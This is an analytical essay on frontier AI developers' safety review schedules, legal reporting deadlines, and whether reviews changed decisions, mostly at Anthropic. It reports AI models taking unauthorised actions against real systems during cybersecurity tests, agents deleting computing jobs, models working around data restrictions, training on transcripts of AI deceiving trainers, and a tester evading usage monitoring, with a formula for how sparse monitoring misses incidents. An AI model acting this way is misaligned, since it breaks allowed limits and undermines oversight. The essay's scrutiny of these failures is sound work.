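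METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a section of each Risk Report. It published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, 73 days after the report (METR, 2026). Its review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings followed on 20 October, 67 days after that report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

Anthropic's policy says it will ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's second review appeared 97 days after the coverage date, but that does not make it late. An outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, requests one. The trust had not done so when the August report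 came out, according to The Next Web. METR may also have received the reports after the public did. Even so, by the time its second review appeared, Anthropic had had three months to train and use new models, and the window for the next Risk Report was to open less than four weeks later.

METR has also run a review on its own dates. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Because the report covered the same period for all four companies, none could choose a convenient time. This is close to a pure standalone review, but it was a pilot that depended on the companies' cooperation, so METR has no recurring schedule yet.

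### Reviews that start with a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly ties reviews to events instead of dates. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not addressed by existing safeguards. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI uses them, and major changes to how people can use an existing model. If it is unclear whether a model qualifies, an internal group of company leaders decides.

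An earlier version, from December 2023, also called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but the 2025 version has no such threshold. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that keep up with frequent releases. Periodic "deep dives", such as testing by human experts, check whether the automated tests are reliable. This division of labour might have solved the problem Anthropic had with its three-month cycle, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the deep dives take place, so outsiders can't tell whether one is overdue.

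A review tied to a release is on time if it is finished before the release, but outsiders usually see only when the company publishes the results. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in late March 2025 and published the first safety information about it roughly three weeks later. Both companies may have finished their tests on time and been slow to write them up, but users had no published results with which to check the risks during those weeks.

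A developer can also decide that no report is due. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. US agencies made the same kind of decision when they moved AI uses out of the high-impact category.

The table compares the schedules in the six developers' voluntary frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so they shared one deadline.

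| Developer | What starts a review | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a much more capable or riskier model | Framework before the Paris deadline. One round of tests three days late in 2024. Second Risk Report on time |
| OpenAI | A new or changed deployment that could reach a capability threshold | Framework before the deadline. System card for deep research about three weeks after launch |
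| Google DeepMind | First release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities (September 2025 version) | Framework before the deadline. Safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launch |
| Microsoft | Checks during a model's main training, at its end and before deployment (February 2025 version) | Framework just before the deadline |
| Meta | A model that may significantly exceed existing ones, plus periodic exercises to identify threats (February 2025 version) | Framework just before the deadline |
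| xAI | Deployment, with benchmark results that a model must meet (August 2025 version) | Draft at the deadline, final framework six months later |

Google DeepMind's schedule was once stricter. Its first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it later dropped its compute figure, possibly because the figure no longer tracked risk well. Developers have learned to improve models considerably after the main training, and this later work adds little to a compute measure designed for that training. But a number that triggers a test also limits a developer's discretion, and none of the three companies replaced its compute figure with another such number.

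### xAI's late framework

On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI published a draft framework that applied only to models not yet in development. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI published the final version on 20 August 2025, 102 days late.

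Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a published safety report. Its model card, a shorter kind of system card, appeared six weeks later, on the same day as the framework. xAI may have had too few staff to write these documents, or the staff may have been too busy, but the delay shows that a company can miss its own announced deadline and continue launching models. The Seoul promise was voluntary and had no penalty.

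The other five developers met the same deadline, so a voluntary date can work. Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks shortly before the summit. The summit gave them a fixed public date with governments and other companies watching, while xAI's second deadline was not tied to any such event.

### What the law now requires

Developers now also have legal deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's and takes effect a year later. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have binding duties under the AI Act and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

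| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Review the framework at least once a year. Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Keep a published framework up to date | Assess the framework at least once a year. Update the report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions |
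| At release | Publish a report before or at release | Similar to California | Send the EU's AI Office a report before release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
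| Penalties possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

California's three-month summary is the only quarterly requirement in the table, and developers can choose a different schedule. If a company tells the state in writing that it will report every six months, and that schedule is reasonable, six months becomes its deadline. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and not to the public, so state officials can tell whether a company is late but customers and journalists can't.

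The EU's six-month rule is also weaker than it first appears. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on complying with these laws, says that OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
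2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, another model under the code's criteria.

These exceptions save work that would probably achieve little. A company that releases a better model every two months will write a new report each time anyway, so the six-month rule matters mainly when releases slow down or a model stays in use for long. But the first exception depends only on the model. People may find new ways to misuse an unchanged model, or a company may connect it to more powerful tools. OpenAI addresses this by separately promising an update if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because of new uses or a serious incident.

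Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act but can propose its own way of doing so, which may not include a six-month update.

### Has the law made reviews more punctual?

It is too early to say. New York's law is not yet in force, and the EU's AI Office could not fine frontier AI developers until August 2026. A Californian framework published on the day the law took effect does not need its first yearly review until the end of December 2026. Neither California nor the EU seems to have announced a fine for a late review. An early accusation under the Californian law concerned safeguards rather than a late review. In February 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied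 this.

Anthropic (2026) says it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law in December 2025, in the last weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) announced its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already public and may have met the requirement in the meantime.

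California law gives large AI developers a stronger reason to review on time. They must comply with the frameworks they publish, so missing a review interval stated in the framework can be a violation. The same rule gives their lawyers a reason to leave precise intervals out, because a promise to review "periodically" is much harder to break than a promise to review every three months.

### Two sets of documents

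OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a voluntary framework and a legal compliance framework. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and its newer compliance framework as an application of it to specific laws. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses its compliance framework for legal requirements.

The companies' legal frameworks and voluntary policies don't cover the same risks. OpenAI's legal framework includes the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help criminals shut down one hospital network might therefore fall under the legal framework but not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's legal framework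 covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the thresholds in its voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research.

The timetables also differ. OpenAI sets fixed intervals only in its legal framework, where it commits to the six-monthly decision on model reports and a yearly assessment of the framework itself. California's law has therefore added dates to a process at OpenAI that had almost none. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months in its voluntary policy. That promise was probably not a response to the law, which doesn't require such a report. If the next report is late, Anthropic will have broken a public promise but probably not the law.

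Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework can be useful, because a company may be more willing to set an ambitious schedule if missing it doesn't lead to a fine. The company can also revise a voluntary policy quickly, as Anthropic did four times between February and July 2026. Under the Californian law, a company that materially changes its legal framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI promises to do this for its own legal framework.

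But two sets of documents also take more staff time and make it harder to tell which reviews are due. To check whether OpenAI has reviewed a model on time, a reader must work out which framework covers the model, whether one of the EU exceptions applies and whether the result is public. Regulators could make this easier without revealing anything sensitive by publishing when each developer's reports were due and when each one arrived.

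## Do frontier developers' reviews change their decisions?

Reviews have changed some important decisions at frontier AI developers, but mostly through tests before a release or investigations after an incident. After testing, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model in May 2025 and withheld another from general release in April 2026. Its scheduled Risk Reports have done more to inform the public than to change what the company does. The first missed that filters against biological weapons had been off for nine months on platforms used by contractors. The second disclosed the gap four months after it ended. The executives who approve these reports also propose changes to the thresholds in the company's policy, and several of those changes have made a threshold harder to cross.

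### Who decides

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. Under that policy, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, when they receive the report and the internal comments.

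Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic would be making such an argument if it accepted that a model was dangerous but kept it available because other companies' models posed much the same danger. If the chief executive and the officer judge the risk to be low, they can approve the report on their own, so whether the board votes on their judgement depends partly on what they decide.

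OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also leaves the decision to management. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the test results and advises leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's directors could presumably overrule their chief executive too, but the company's policy doesn't describe a step for doing so. Ordinarily, either company can go ahead with a release without a director's approval.

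Executives know the models and can decide quickly, but they are also responsible for revenue, which a delayed release reduces. Anthropic's policy has some safeguards against this conflict. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these allegations. The trust can also order an outside review, and thezvi thinks it should do so for the next report at the latest.

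A Risk Report also comes too late to stop a launch, because it covers models that are already in use. Anthropic decides on each release separately, based on the tests it describes in the system card. A Risk Report can still lead the company to add safeguards or withdraw a model.

### The filters that were off

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its most capable models with classifiers that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed these classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them among its safeguards against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

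At that time the filters were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers for training. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, about 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026, and about 133 million exchanges took place. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic had not. Anthropic now thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

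The February report therefore relied on careful vetting of exempt users while tens of thousands of people had an unintended exemption. Anthropic later said it had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. Rotterdam's auditors had found a similar problem in their city, which had no full list of its algorithms. A developer could guard against this by listing every way people can reach a model and sending a harmless test request through each to see whether the filter blocks it.

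To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

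This is reassuring, but it depends on the quality of the search. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many of them are harmless. To estimate how many harmful transcripts the search missed, staff would have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Anthropic also argues that most conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company thinks meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. That is plausible, but the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months, so short conversations alone don't rule out repeated contact.

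Neither The Next Web nor thezvi explains how Anthropic discovered the gap, so their accounts don't show whether a review led Anthropic to fix it. The February report clearly didn't, and the August one appeared four months after the filters were back on. In April an outsider also tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had used models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Staff investigating that tip might well have noticed the missing filters, since both problems concerned the same platforms. But The Next Web describes them as separate incidents and doesn't connect the two discoveries.

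The August report did make the gap public. The policy requires each report to discuss notable cases in which safeguards differed from what the previous report described, so Anthropic could not easily have fixed the problem without disclosing it. Anthropic also raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, and acknowledged that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. It says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for them.

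### What a higher rating changes

The two reports rate the same four risks.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later revised to low | Low but not negligible |
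| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The policy attaches no consequence to a rating change from "very low" to "low", and thezvi points out that these terms have no strict definition. A higher rating changes only the paperwork unless new safeguards or restrictions come with it.

The rating for misalignment rose mainly because of an outside test. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to rud.is, the models took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. Anthropic said its own arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that it was now less certain. The test took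 place after the period the report had to cover, so Anthropic could have left it for the next report.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal messages, documents and code. A model reviewing an assessment of itself has a conflict of interest, but the output included real criticism. Two of the points were that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely when it could have left out only the sensitive details. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that, with more time, two of them would have been worth discussing in more detail.

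The report came out on the last day of its 30-day limit. A deadline can ensure that a report comes out, but criticism that arrives shortly before the deadline has little chance of changing the text.

### METR's reviews

The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

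Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give accurate estimates in such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating all of it.

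If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR revised its review to account for the expected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* omits the earlier objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but METR still finds the conclusion inadequately supported.

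The review therefore improved a document but didn't change a decision about Opus 4.6, which customers had already been using for about three months. It also didn't apply to the more capable Mythos Preview, which had appeared in the meantime.

METR had asked for evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. This may be why the next report, in August, included a test of how many past problems at Anthropic a model can trace to their cause. The test is more informative than a small survey. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 solved 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff.

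METR had a more direct effect when it attacked a safeguard than when it assessed an argument. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of how employees use its models, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, rud.is reports. A company can often answer criticism of its reasoning by improving the reasoning, but a finding like this shows it what to repair.

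METR's review of the August report's misalignment section had tighter limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, called their review relatively lightweight and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously. Under Anthropic's policy for full external reviews, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

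### A competitor's disclosure

In April 2026, Claude began attacking real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have involved only simulated ones, and Anthropic didn't notice for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar points out that the company started checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

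Anthropic says the incidents involved three models, all running without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a later, much larger search. All four cases in the article occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

Sparse monitoring helps explain the delay. According to rud.is, the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in a category of traffic of which Anthropic's monitors checked 0.2%. If the monitors pick each step of an incident at random, the chance that they see at least one step is:

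chance of seeing an incident = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of steps)

If monitors check 0.2% of traffic, the chance that they check at least one step of a ten-step incident is about 2%. At 25%, the share they checked for potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, it is about 94%. The chance of detecting the incident is lower, because a monitor can check a step and fail to identify it as harmful.

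The search led to larger changes than either Risk Report. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, temporarily stopped its own tests and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

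Other failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also came to light in ways that had little to do with a schedule.

| Failure | What brought it to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used models outside their assigned work | A tip from outside | Anthropic closed the route the same day |
| Claude attacked real systems during tests | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Paused tests, wider monitoring and conditions for partners |
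| Unmonitored AI agents deleted many computing jobs | The deletions themselves | Controls that would probably have stopped the agents |
| Anthropic again trained models on transcripts of AI deceiving its trainers | An investigation of worrying behaviour in a recent model | Disclosure in the August report |

Routine checks can still be useful, because problems they catch early are less likely to become incidents. While training Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, Anthropic found a bug that was teaching the model to misbehave and to report its misbehaviour. According to thezvi, fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from the point before the bad data entered.

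Anthropic has since published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), part of a planned series of more frequent reports separate from its system cards and Risk Reports. The report describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not have to wait for the next Risk Report to make or explain that decision.

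### Decisions that followed a review

The clearest early example of a review changing a decision dates from May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy required, including the filters. The policy had given staff a reason to prepare these protections in advance, and Anthropic counts such pressure among the policy's successes. But nobody made sure that the decision applied everywhere, and the gap on the contractor platforms began with the same release.

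In April 2026, pre-release tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic kept it from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. According to rud.is, a model of this class became generally available only once the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its filters block more requests.

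Cyberattacks are not among the four risks in Anthropic's policy, so no threshold required this restriction. A review attached to the release process led to one of the strictest release decisions the company has made. The people who made that decision deserve credit, but users depended on their judgement rather than on the policy.

Anthropic's August report also describes a review before staff start to use a new model. Anthropic first limited Model 2 to parts of the company with better controls. thezvi welcomes this but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions. Much of its evidence also comes from earlier versions of the model. If the company never plans to release a model, this internal review may be the only one before the model is used.

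A less visible example is Anthropic's policy on how long it keeps customers' data. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had finished an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. By August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. The study probably contributed to this decision. Some customers want no data retained and will dislike the change.

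Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra this rating for cyber risk. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its own tests supported the rating, because both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. If OpenAI has already specified the safeguards when it gives the rating, it can continue development. That would be good preparation, but from outside it would look as if the rating had no effect.

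### Changing the thresholds

A developer can also respond to a worrying result by changing the rule. Anthropic's record of policy changes lists several that made a rule less strict.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt leads to more testing, but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not justify them |
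| May 2025 | Protection against theft no longer has to cover any sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| February 2026 | Some commitments become recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot control the overall risk |
| May 2026 | A new narrower test for help with new kinds of weapons | It matches the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | AI that speeds up research does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold should detect runaway acceleration |

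Anthropic also made changes in the other direction, adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help with state weapons programmes in 2025. But the timing of the exclusion of insiders was awkward, because it took effect eight days before Anthropic first released a model under that security standard.

The May 2026 change mattered for the next Risk Report because Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. The change replaced a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" groups trying to make new kinds of weapons with one for AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

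Anthropic has committed to applying its protections to a wider range of uses when a model crosses this threshold, so the wording has practical consequences. However, thezvi notes that Anthropic had already put very strict filters on biology questions for Mythos 5, as if it took the danger seriously whatever the label.

A numerical example illustrates the July change. Suppose that AI systems used to improve ninefold in effective scale each year without help from AI, but would now improve only threefold without it because the easy advances are gone. If AI assistance brings the rate back to ninefold, it has doubled the pace, since two years at threefold also make ninefold. But overall progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not crossed. Crossing it through faster progress would take a rate of about 81-fold a year. The threshold would also be crossed if AI became able to replace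 all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But the same threshold determines when an outside review becomes compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report. A company where AI does much of the research could stay below it for a long time, during which outsiders would have less right to check the company's account. Anthropic could fix this by setting a lower threshold for the outside review. Anthropic already says in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible.

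The February 2026 rewrite caused the most disagreement. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new policy drops that promise because, if only the careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

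Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had argued for it for about a year and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He points out that the policy always allowed revisions, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause alone if necessary.

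There is some evidence for the distortion. The old three-month test interval had already led to rushed tests. In February 2026 Anthropic also reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. When so much depends on one threshold, experts may spend their time arguing about whether a model has crossed it instead of examining what harm the model could do and how to prevent it. Anthropic avoided some of this by writing a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

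thezvi's reply is that a commitment is most useful when the company would rather not keep it. A team that is about to release a model will find reasons why a threshold should not count, and some of them will be wrong. thezvi accepts that companies must be able to loosen rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but wants much stronger grounds for a change that affects a pending decision. On the decisions themselves, thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly made good ones about what to release and when.

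Anthropic's process for changing its rules offers some protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust, so directors have more say over the thresholds than over most Risk Reports. Anthropic could strengthen this protection by judging models against both the old and the new wording in the first report after a change. It could still correct a bad rule, and readers could see whether a model would have crossed the old threshold.
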